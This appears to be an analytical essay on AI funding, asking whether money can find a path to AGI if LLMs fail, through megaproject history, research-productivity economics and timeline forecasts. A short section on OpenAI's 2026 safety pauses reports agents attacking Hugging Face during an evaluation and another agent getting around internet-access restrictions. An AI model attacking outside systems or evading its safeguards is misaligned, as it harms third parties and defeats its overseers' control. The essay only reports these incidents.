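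Investors can be wrong in both directions. They paid for too many telecoms networks in the 1990s and then withdrew, but the internet went on to transform the economy. Their withdrawal was evidence about telecoms companies' profits, not about whether the technology worked. They could also keep funding LLMs for decades because office software makes money, even if LLMs never lead to AGI. Lowering $q$ because AI shares fell would be no better justified than raising it because they soared.

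Spending has not clearly fallen yet. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. Customers seemed more confident. None of the 180 technology executives surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, but that survey ran from May to July, before the market fell.

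A cut would also take time to reach AI developers. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Because money takes a long time to produce compute, new chips and data centres would keep arriving for a while after investors lost interest.

### The safety pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its AI work even though it had the money and chips to continue. In August, it announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models.

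Two weeks of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 comes to about $1.9 billion, although the August pause left only part of that compute idle. A larger budget alone would not have ended either pause, because the company needed better safeguards and enough testing to trust them. Money can pay for that work, but some tests have to wait for the results of others. According to thezvi, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, so the pauses had not stopped releases for long.

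## Can money find another path if this one is wrong?

If LLMs are the wrong path, a company that wants AGI has to pay for a discovery, which is harder to buy than a data centre. Once engineers know the principle behind something, they can list what they need to build it, and a sponsor can pay for that. Until then, the sponsor is paying people to search for the principle, and they may search in the wrong place.

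### Building and discovering

People who want governments to spend heavily on AI often call for a new Manhattan Project or a new Apollo. Both programmes succeeded, but three later ones that tried to create machine intelligence or simulate a brain mostly didn't.

| Programme | Aim | Dates | Cost at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | Build an atomic bomb before Germany did | 1942–46 | about $2 billion | Bombs of two designs, both used in 1945 |
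| Apollo (US) | Land people on the Moon by 1970 | 1961–72 | about $26 billion | Six landings, the first in July 1969 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and understand language | 1982–92 | over $400 million | Fast prototypes that few people used |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Machine intelligence for military use | 1983–93 | about $1 billion | Better parallel computers, but no machine intelligence |
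| Human Brain Project (EU) | Simulate a whole human brain | 2013–23 | about €600 million | Brain atlases and research tools, but no such simulation |

Physicists understood the principle of the bomb before the US army began to build it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would make a bomb. Their figure was far too low, but the amount actually needed could still fit in an aircraft. President Roosevelt approved the main construction spending at the end of 1942, a few weeks after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. More than four-fifths of the money went on the plants that made the uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

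Nobody knew the best way to separate uranium-235, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three methods and eventually used them one after another. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its plutonium bomb design wouldn't work and had to switch to a much harder one. Money helped with both problems because the physicists could say exactly what a solution had to do.

When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, the country had 15 minutes' experience of putting people in space. But engineers had known since 1903 how to work out the propellant a rocket needs. If the exhaust leaves the engine at speed $v_e$, and the rocket must change its own speed by $\Delta v$, then its mass before the burn, $m_0$, and after it, $m_1$, are related by

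$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon takes a speed change of about 3.1 kilometres a second, and the exhaust of a hydrogen engine of that time left at about 4.1. The rocket equation then gives a starting mass about 2.1 times the final mass, so slightly more than half of the departing mass had to be propellant. Nobody has an equation like this for AGI. The closest is the scaling law for LLMs, which predicts a model's loss but not what the model can do.

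Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry bet on the wrong principle. Its researchers believed that a computer would become intelligent if it could draw logical inferences quickly enough from a large store of facts and rules. They built parallel machines that made more than 100 million inferences a second, roughly the lower end of their target. But slow inference wasn't what stopped computers from understanding language, and ordinary workstations were soon running similar programs more cheaply. The project failed because of its approach rather than its management, and more money would have bought faster machines of the same kind.

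Fear of the Japanese programme helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, get money for its own. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Each depended on new chips, computers and software for vision and reasoning being ready on schedule. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes how hard the agency found it to connect the pieces, so management was partly at fault. The technical path was too, because much of the plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules.

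Some of DARPA's money did help an approach that hardly featured in the plan. Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN on Warp, a parallel computer the initiative had funded, and by 1989 the network could steer a van along a path.

The Human Brain Project's main problem was its goal. Its first leader, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. When the project began in 2013, scientists had mapped the complete wiring of only one animal, a worm with 302 neurons, and nobody could fully reproduce even the worm's behaviour from the map. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Management was also at fault. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting how the leaders ran the project and what they had left out. The project then replaced its leadership and turned to building tools.

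Five programmes can't establish a rule, especially since it is easy to decide in hindsight which principles people really knew. Physicists have understood since the late 1930s how fusion powers the Sun, but nobody has built a fusion power station. Sponsors have also more or less ordered some discoveries. Bell Labs wanted a solid replacement for the vacuum tube, and its researchers produced the transistor in 1947. But they knew what the new device had to do and could test in an afternoon whether it worked. A laboratory looking for a new kind of learning has a harder job, because a method that works on a small problem may be useless on a large one.

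Whether the pursuit of AGI today is more like Apollo or Japan's Fifth Generation project depends on whether LLMs are the right path. Yann LeCun evidently thinks it is more like the Fifth Generation. He told an audience in April that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The comparison is partly unfair to LLMs, because few people ever wanted the Japanese machines, while LLMs have many millions of users and have done several things that LeCun and others said they couldn't. But LLMs could be useful without leading to AGI.

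### Why ten times the money doesn't buy ten times the ideas

A government or company that wanted a new approach could fund many more research teams. How much this would help depends on whether the teams try different things.

Suppose there are five possible directions, exactly one of them is right, and nobody has any idea which. A team working in the right direction has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer within a year, independently of the other teams. If ten teams all choose the same direction, the chance that somebody finds the answer is

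$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.7^{10}) \approx 19\%$$

If two teams go in each direction, two are certain to be in the right one, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^2 = 51$ per cent. Doubling the number of teams to twenty raises that chance to 76 per cent if they spread out evenly. If they all go in one direction, doubling raises the chance of success by only about half a point, because it can't exceed the 20 per cent chance that they chose the right direction.

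Concentrating is sometimes better than spreading out. If one direction had an 80 per cent chance of being right, ten teams would do best to all work on it, which would give them a 78 per cent chance of success. The leading AI companies presumably see LLMs this way. Their choice makes sense for them if they are right about the odds, but it leaves very few teams working on other directions if they are wrong.

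Secrecy adds to the duplication. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that the big laboratories had tried his ARC test, got bad results and published nothing. The next laboratory had to pay to discover the same thing. The contest that he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched that year tried to avoid this. It offered a little over a million dollars in prizes, and winners had to put their solution or paper in the public domain. Knoop planned to spend the months after each round sharing the best methods, so that everyone would start the next round from the same point. The sponsor of a prize also pays only for success, so it doesn't have to choose a research direction in advance. But competitors must pay for their own failures, which few can afford when an experiment costs $100 million.

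Some ideas also can't come until others have, as with the transformer in 2017. Its inventors kept the attention mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added to a translation network in 2014, and discarded most of the design around it. A rich sponsor couldn't have commissioned the transformer in 2005, because that mechanism didn't exist yet.

#### Are ideas getting harder to find?

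Even on a path that is clearly working, more research money tends to buy less than proportional progress. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Let $g$ be the growth rate, $S$ the number of researchers and $\alpha$ the growth that each researcher contributes, so that

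$$g = \alpha S$$

Between the early 1970s and 2014, $g$ stayed roughly constant while $S$ rose about 18-fold, so $\alpha$, the productivity of research, must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7 per cent a year. The economists calculated $S$ by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the finding applies to money as well as people. To keep the same pace, the industry had to double real research spending about every ten years.

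Research productivity might fall only within a single line of work, so that researchers could move to a new one where easy discoveries remain. A new approach to AI could then make quick progress with little money at first. To check this, Bloom and his co-authors looked at individual companies, whose research includes work on new products, and at the American economy as a whole. They found that research productivity had fallen in both. But these averages don't rule out an occasional new field where ideas are easy to find, which is what anyone who funds an alternative to LLMs is hoping for.

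Other critics object to measuring progress by growth rates. Each doubling adds more transistors to a chip than all the earlier doublings together, so a researcher in 2014 added vastly more transistors than one in 1971. Growth rates are still the better measure of how fast computers improve. It is less clear that either measure applies to AGI, because we don't know whether AGI needs many more steady improvements or one new idea.

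### What investors now spend on alternatives

LeCun, who oversaw the development of Meta's Llama models before he left the company last year, has had little trouble raising money to develop a replacement. His start-up AMI Labs, which works on world models, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

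David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, has raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants AI agents to learn by trial and error in simulated environments, without relying on human text, which he compares to a fossil fuel (City AM, *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), but has said very little about its work. Emulate was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million for world models (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

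Leaving out Emulate's unfinished deal, the other three have raised about $5.1 billion. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power by the end of 2030, about 250 times as much.

That ratio compares money already raised with money that the two companies expect to spend over several years. A yearly comparison is fairer. If the three start-ups make their $5.1 billion last three years, they will spend $1.7 billion a year between them. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about 29 times as much and enough to use up the start-ups' $5.1 billion in 37 days.

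We can't be sure that all of the $5.1 billion is going to alternatives, because nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows how much its approach differs from an LLM. The total also excludes universities, smaller companies and the large laboratories, which may be the biggest funders. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Before LeCun left, Meta had built V-JEPA 2, a version of his architecture, which let a robot move objects it hadn't seen before. The companies don't publish what they spend on such work, but Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects this year. One per cent of that is $7.3 billion, more than the three start-ups have raised in total.

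#### How much does a discovery cost?

A small budget matters less for discovering an idea than for scaling it up later. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, that run would cost about $1,300. This excludes salaries and failed experiments, which must have cost far more, but it is tiny compared with the cost of the models others later built on the idea. A start-up with a billion dollars can pay for many thousands of experiments of this size.

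A billion dollars can't pay for many attempts at the scale of today's leading models. If the new method looks good only when trained with $100 million worth of compute, that money buys ten attempts at most, with nothing left for staff. The start-ups probably have enough money to find an idea that works at a small scale. They would need much more to prove that it leads to AGI, though they could presumably raise it if their early results were impressive.

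This assumes that investors are still lending and buying shares when the results come in. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs and Ineffable, and Google has invested in Ineffable. Nvidia and Google both earn a great deal from the LLM boom, so if LLMs disappointed investors badly enough, the alternatives could lose their funding just when people most needed them. Something like this happened at the end of the 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed and sponsors lost interest in many other kinds of AI too.

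### Did OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years?

In the same 2024 interview, Chollet called LLMs "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had caused other leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that the excitement over LLMs had taken people and money from every other idea.

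Both complaints have some merit. He pointed out that laboratories published nearly all their best results until about 2020. Knoop added that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and Google's Gemini paper gave no technical details, even though the transformer itself came out of open publication. Unusual ideas are also harder to fund than popular ones. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known researchers in the field, has said that fundamental AI research is difficult to fund. A student with an equally unusual idea but no such reputation is more likely to take a job improving an LLM.

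But Chollet's figure of five to ten years is hard to defend. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and he was speaking in June 2024. Even if every other kind of AI research had stopped when GPT-3 appeared, the field would have lost only four years by then, so his estimate must include years he expected it to lose later. He assumed that the alternatives would remain short of people and money, but investors have since put billions into them.

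Chollet also recalled that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. But the number of researchers working on alternatives to LLMs can grow even as their share of the field collapses. If we take the thousand literally and 99 per cent of researchers now work on LLMs, the remaining 1 per cent is still ten times as many people as the whole field had then. It would be fewer only if LLMs employed more than 99.9 per cent. And if progress per person really has slowed, the pattern that Bloom and his co-authors found in chips could explain it even if LLMs hadn't drawn researchers away from other work, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first.

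The new money probably wouldn't have gone to Chollet's preferred research if LLMs had never existed. Most of it came from companies and investors who saw a product they could sell, and without ChatGPT they would have put it into something else, such as online advertising or warehouses. His complaint is strongest for grants and talented researchers, because both were already in the field and could move from one kind of AI to another.

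Several people have since moved back. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever all left companies that make LLMs. Ineffable has added six people it calls cofounders, including veterans of Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Emulate's founders worked on DeepMind's Genie world models. Their former employers had paid them for years to learn how to run large experiments. But LLM companies can still hire researchers away from the alternatives, and they have far more money to do it.

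#### An off-ramp that kept going

The claim that OpenAI set AGI back also assumes that LLMs are the wrong path. If they are the right one, moving people to work on them brought AGI closer.

In the interview, Patel described friends who agreed that scale alone wasn't enough, but expected developers to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years by rewarding models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Chollet doubted it would be so simple. He thought the large memory was the easy part and reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later, and in December that model's successor, o3, solved most of Chollet's test, which GPT-4o had almost entirely failed.

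Chollet could still be right that LLMs won't become AGI. But the companies he accused of holding the field back quickly found at least one idea that he expected to require a different kind of system. They found it partly because they had enough money to try many things on top of a model that already worked.

#### When does diversion outweigh the gain?

In the earlier worked example, extra LLM spending added ten points to $F_1$, the chance of AGI by 2032 if LLMs are the right path. The sceptic puts the probability $q$ that they are at 30 per cent, so for her this adds 3 points to the overall chance of AGI by 2032. The spending lowers that overall chance only if it reduces $F_2$, the chance of AGI by then if LLMs are the wrong path, by more than $3/0.7$, or 4.3 points. Since $F_2$ was 15 per cent in the example, a diversion that delayed the alternatives by even a few years could easily lower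 it that much.

For the believer, with $q$ at 70 per cent, the direct gain is 7 points. $F_2$ would have to fall by more than 23 points to cancel that, and it can't fall by more than 15. So with these numbers, a sceptic needs to settle the dispute about diversion, but someone who thinks LLMs are probably the right path doesn't. Chollet's complaint is consistent with his low opinion of LLMs, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't share that opinion.

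$F_2$ could also rise, because several alternatives would use what LLM developers have built. Chollet's own proposal, for example, is a system that solves a new problem by searching for a short program that fits one or two examples. This needs very little data, but with 150 basic operations to choose from at each step, there are about $6\times10^{21}$ possible ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice at each step to the five most promising operations, about ten million programs would remain, which a computer can search quickly.

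Chollet said he wanted deep learning to guide the search in this way, and he expected a good solution to his test would use "LLMs in particular" for some of it. So under his plan, some of the money spent on LLMs pays for a component of the system he hopes will replace them. LLM companies also sell coding agents, which researchers working on other approaches can use to write their software. It is hard to say how much a better coding agent helps someone who lacks the central idea.

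### The hardware lottery

Neural networks once depended on money spent for a different purpose. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, the field had largely given up on his approach in favour of hand-written rules. Researchers had a good method for training networks with several layers by 1986, but ordinary computers were too slow for large ones.

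The solution was the graphics chip, whose development computer gamers had paid for. Graphics chips draw scenes quickly by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet for about a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia made for gamers. In that year's main competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. Chips made for games turned out to be far more useful for AI than the special hardware on which the Fifth Generation project had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

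In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker used this history to argue that a research idea can succeed because it suits existing computers rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades on unsuitable hardware, then succeeded when suitable hardware became available. One of her more recent examples of an idea held back by hardware is the capsule network, a design that Hinton helped to develop. Its operations ran so slowly on the available chips that even small experiments took a long time, and researchers could hardly find out whether it worked well at a large scale.

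Spending on chips for LLMs can help or hold back an alternative, depending on what the alternative is. Ineffable provides some evidence that it helps. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls Ineffable an "anti-LLM" developer, but the company will train its agents on the same new Nvidia chips that LLM companies want. LeCun's architecture also consists of neural networks and runs on such chips.

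Sutton's vision of an agent that learns from each experience as it happens suits them much less. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Suppose each weight takes two bytes, and the chip does two operations with it for each example. If the chip handles one example at a time, it can do no more than

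$$\frac{3.35\times10^{12}}{2}\times 2 = 3.35\times10^{12}\ \text{operations per second}$$

or about 0.3 per cent of what it is capable of. It spends nearly all its time waiting for the weights to arrive. LLM developers avoid this by processing hundreds of examples together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it hundreds of times. Silver can do the same by running many simulations in parallel with one shared set of weights. A single robot that learns from its own life has only one stream of experience, so it gets no such saving unless its network is small enough to fit in the chip's fast internal memory.

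Chollet's program search has a different problem. Each candidate program may do something different at every step, but these chips work best when they do the same thing many times. The network that guides the search would run well on them, but the search itself might run better on ordinary processors.

A rich enough company could design new chips for whichever approach it preferred. But a chip takes years to design and costs far more than a start-up can risk on an unproven method, so researchers usually have to prove the method first on chips that don't suit it. The LLM boom gave other approaches better standard chips, but it also made those chips more expensive because start-ups now compete for them with LLM companies.

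### Fashion or results?

In July 2026, an essay in *The Atlantic* set off a dispute about whether the industry had chosen LLMs because they were fashionable or because they worked. The history partly supports both explanations, but it supports the second more.

The leading laboratories worked on other approaches before LLMs. OpenAI spent much of its early effort on reinforcement learning, and in 2019 it beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. DeepMind became famous for Go. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, after GPT-3 had shown that one network trained on text could do many tasks it hadn't been trained for, while the Dota 2 system could play only that game. Companies that had invested heavily in other approaches therefore had good reasons to switch. Investors' excitement doesn't lower a model's loss, so fashion can't easily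 explain why LLMs kept improving afterwards either.

Fashion helps explain why so few companies kept looking for alternatives. Once LLMs worked, a manager could easily defend choosing them, but would have looked foolish for choosing an obscure alternative that failed. The industry also judged each approach on chips that suited some better than others. LLMs beat the alternatives people tried, given the money and hardware those alternatives got, but this doesn't show that LLMs would beat every alternative on equal terms.

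An equal test is hard to arrange because nobody will spend $100 million training a capsule network to find out how good it would be. Researchers can compare small versions cheaply, but the results might mislead them, because the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with compute. A small enough test in 2017 would have made the transformer look like a modest improvement, and a similar test today could understate the advantage of its successor.

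## How long would AGI be delayed if a new approach is needed?

If LLMs can't become AGI, somebody has to discover an approach that can, scale it up from a small experiment to a large model, and do whatever work remains before the result counts as AGI. The delay depends on how long these stages take, but it is shorter than their total because the search for alternatives has already begun. Suppose AGI would have come in 2032 if LLMs were the right path, and a different approach produces it in 2038. The stages take twelve years from today but delay AGI by only six.

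### Waiting for a discovery

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that AGI could be close even if it needs a new approach. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he expects an advance of that size to take about nine more, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. He expects an advance as big as deep learning to take about sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within five. Many people who think LLMs will lead to AGI also expect it to take about three to five years.

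Alexander gets these figures from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. In this case, what has lasted is the period without another comparable advance. If $T$ is the time since the last one, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

To see why, suppose the gap between the last advance and the next is $G$ years, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. Then the fraction of the gap that has passed, $T/G$, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. We wait more than $t$ years if $G$ is greater than $T+t$, which means $T/G$ is less than $T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is $T/(T+t)$.

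With $T$ at nine, the formula gives a 75 per cent chance of waiting more than three years, which matches Alexander's 25 per cent chance of an earlier discovery. It also gives a 50 per cent chance of waiting more than nine years and a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27. Alexander mentions this long tail only to explain why his early figure is three years and not half of nine.

In 1969, the physicist Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old (Toby Ord, *The Lindy Effect*, 2023). He predicted that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. The same calculation for the transformer gives an even chance that the wait will be between 3 and 27 years.

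#### Which past advance is comparable?

The answer depends heavily on which landmark we start from.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

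Alexander reasonably goes back to the transformer and deep learning, because critics such as Yann LeCun usually say that the field went wrong at LLMs. But how far back to go depends on what LLMs lack, which nobody knows. If they lack only the ability to keep learning after deployment, the missing advance might be no bigger than chain-of-thought reasoning.

On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from deep learning, and the later gaps are seven, five and two years. Discoveries may be coming faster, but people who write such lists also tend to remember more of the recent past. By 2050, few of them may think chain-of-thought reasoning belongs on the same list as deep learning.

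#### How much can one number tell us?

The formula uses only the time since the last advance. Ord warns that Gott's argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else, and that any further information about the kind of thing we are predicting should change the estimate. We know more than that about AI research, including how long earlier advances took.

One way to use those earlier gaps is to assume that big advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally plausible before we looked at the evidence. If $n$ advances came in the last $Y$ years, then

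$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \left(\frac{Y}{Y+t}\right)^{n+1}$$

If we start counting just after the transformer, $n$ is zero and $Y$ is nine, which gives Alexander's formula. If we start just after the multi-layer perceptron, there are two advances in 59 years, deep learning and the transformer. The median wait for the next advance then rises from nine years to fifteen, and the time by which it has a 25 per cent chance of arriving rises from three years to six.

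This calculation probably gives too much weight to the slow decades after 1967, when far fewer people worked on AI. Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers usually make up for ideas getting harder to find, so the time between advances stays about the same. Since the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems may soon join them, he expects the next advance sooner than Lindy's law predicts. That is plausible for work on LLMs, but since most of the new researchers work on LLMs, their growing numbers are weaker evidence about how soon somebody will find an alternative.

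Gott's predictions have done well in tests, but partly because they are so vague. Ord reports that Gott made predictions for the 44 plays running on Broadway when his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range he had given a 95 per cent chance. That range runs from a thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times it. For the next transformer, it would be twelve weeks to 351 years.

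Ord also shows that the median can be right on average but a poor guide to any one case. If we guessed that everyone would live as many more years as they have lived so far, about half our guesses would be too high and half too low, but we would expect an 80-year-old to reach 160. In 2009, the formula would have given a median of 42 more years until the first landmark after the multi-layer perceptron. On Alexander's dates, deep learning arrived in 2010.

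#### What if AGI needs two discoveries?

Alexander's figures are for a single advance. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs one or two, and needing two would make a large difference to the delay.

Suppose researchers need two advances as big as the transformer and can't start on the second until they have the first. Suppose also that each wait follows the curve for $T=9$, independently of the other. If the first takes $x$ years, the second has to come within the remaining $9-x$. The chance of getting both within nine years is

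$$\int_0^9 \frac{9}{(9+x)^2}\cdot\frac{9-x}{18-x}\,dx = \frac{1}{3}-\frac{2}{9}\ln 2 \approx 18\%$$

compared with 50 per cent for one. The median wait for both is about 28 years.

Treating the two waits as independent is a little too pessimistic. A quick first advance would suggest that such advances are common, so we would expect the second sooner. If both advances share one constant but unknown rate, the chance of getting both within nine years is 25 per cent, and the median wait is about 22 years. On either assumption, if the chance of one advance within three years is 25 per cent, the chance of two is roughly 5 per cent. Hassabis expects AGI within three years, so he must either think the missing innovations are smaller than the transformer or know of promising work on them.

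The wait could also be zero, because an existing approach may already contain the right idea. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that LLMs will become AGI, points out that many other approaches have been in development for years or decades, and that few people have heard of them because they haven't yet done anything impressive. The formula estimates the wait until an idea like the transformer appears, but it may take longer for people to recognise it.

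### Scaling up with the data centres that already exist

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up, and argues that the scaling up won't have to happen again. If somebody invents a new approach in 2030, a leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

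OpenAI's reasoning models are some evidence for this. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, recalls that it got its first convincing results on training reasoning at scale in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model about fifteen months later. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said that reasoning had an "overhang" of computing power, data and more efficient algorithms. That is, the company already had much of what it needed to improve the new method quickly.

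But OpenAI was adding reasoning to LLMs that it had already pretrained. A replacement for LLMs would have to start from a much smaller model. The largest model in the original transformer paper cost about $1,300 to train at today's rental prices, and reaching $100 million takes almost five tenfold increases in training cost. A developer could skip some of them, but would then risk wasting a very expensive run on a flaw that a cheaper run would have revealed. If each increase takes six months of training, testing and repairs, five take two and a half years. More money can't shorten this by much, because each run depends on what the developer learned from the one before.

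Scaling also took up only part of the five years after the transformer. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In between, it learned how to train models on human feedback, which Alexander counts as a separate landmark. Today's data centres would have got OpenAI to GPT-3 sooner, but they might not have helped it much in learning to train on feedback.

#### Chips and tools

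The new approach also has to run efficiently on existing chips. LeCun's networks do, but a single agent that learns continuously from its own experience would leave most of a chip's capacity idle. If an approach needed different chips, companies could still use the existing buildings and power supplies but would have to wait several years for the chips.

It is also unclear how much existing software would help a new approach. In the comments on Bouchard (2025), *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, titotal objected that developers have tuned their tools for the current approach. titotal compared counting those tools as a head start for its successor to saying in 2020 that the work put into Google searches should have made LLMs easy. Byrnes replied that some of that earlier work did help, since AI researchers later relied on software that engineers had built in the early 2010s for cloud computing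 and very large datasets. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted that software made for deep learning would be much use outside it. So existing software probably gives a large head start to another kind of neural network and a much smaller one to something like program search.

#### Would companies switch?

According to Alexander, leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the proposals they "already have lying around". He then expects progress to resume at the old rate from wherever LLMs left off. He concludes that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs never become AGI.

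This is hard to reconcile with his nine-year median. A few months of trying old proposals can produce the next approach only if it is already among them, and in that case companies don't have to wait nine years for it. Both arguments could be partly right if researchers have already had the idea but nobody has tested it at scale. The delay would then depend mostly on the later stages.

LLMs might also keep getting better at mathematics and office work, and earning more money, without ever acquiring whatever ability they lack. Companies would then have little reason to switch to another approach, and people working on alternatives would have to do without the largest data centres.

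### From an obscure paper to AGI

Bouchard's October 2025 post claims that even if researchers found the right approach soon, they would be extremely unlikely to turn it into a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied with the example of LLMs. In 2018, the approach consisted of little more than a paper or two, and the best AI systems couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, LLMs could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, which most people in 2018 would have called absurd.

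Bouchard answered that the example fails whether or not LLMs are the path to AGI. If they are, they still hadn't reached it after seven years, and even people with short timelines expected another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen. If they aren't, their progress shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, and that much progress may not be enough to reach AGI.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that seven years will be enough, but Byrnes argued only that it might be. He agreed that the chance of getting from obscure papers to AGI in seven years isn't above 90 per cent, but said that Bouchard had given no reason to believe it is below 10 per cent. Bouchard admitted that the claim was "just an intuition" from watching AI progress. Byrnes's own starting point was about 50 per cent, though he later said that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had put the chance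 below 20 per cent.

Bouchard then offered other comparisons. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, in 1970 and the image-recognition network AlexNet. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI, which is at least twelve years from when he published it in 2022. Richard Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25 per cent chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, though he may not have meant that they would also have built AGI by then.

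Byrnes was skeptical of researchers' forecasts of their own work. Wilbur Wright, for example, once thought he was 50 years from flying but flew two years later. Byrnes also pointed out that Sutton's estimate hardly supports the claim that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely.

#### When does the clock start?

Much of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes agreed that an approach takes far more than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, but he was counting from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within two years if a new approach could use language and solve problems that current LLMs can't.

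Neither starting point is quite right for a timeline, because we want to know how long AGI will take from today. If the right approach first appeared in a 2010 paper, it could take 20 years in total and still produce AGI in 2030, so Bouchard's 41 years for backpropagation are consistent with an early date. Byrnes's two years start from the last obscure paper, which we can't recognise until the impressive results arrive. They would therefore give us a late warning, and we can't use them to predict when the two years will start.

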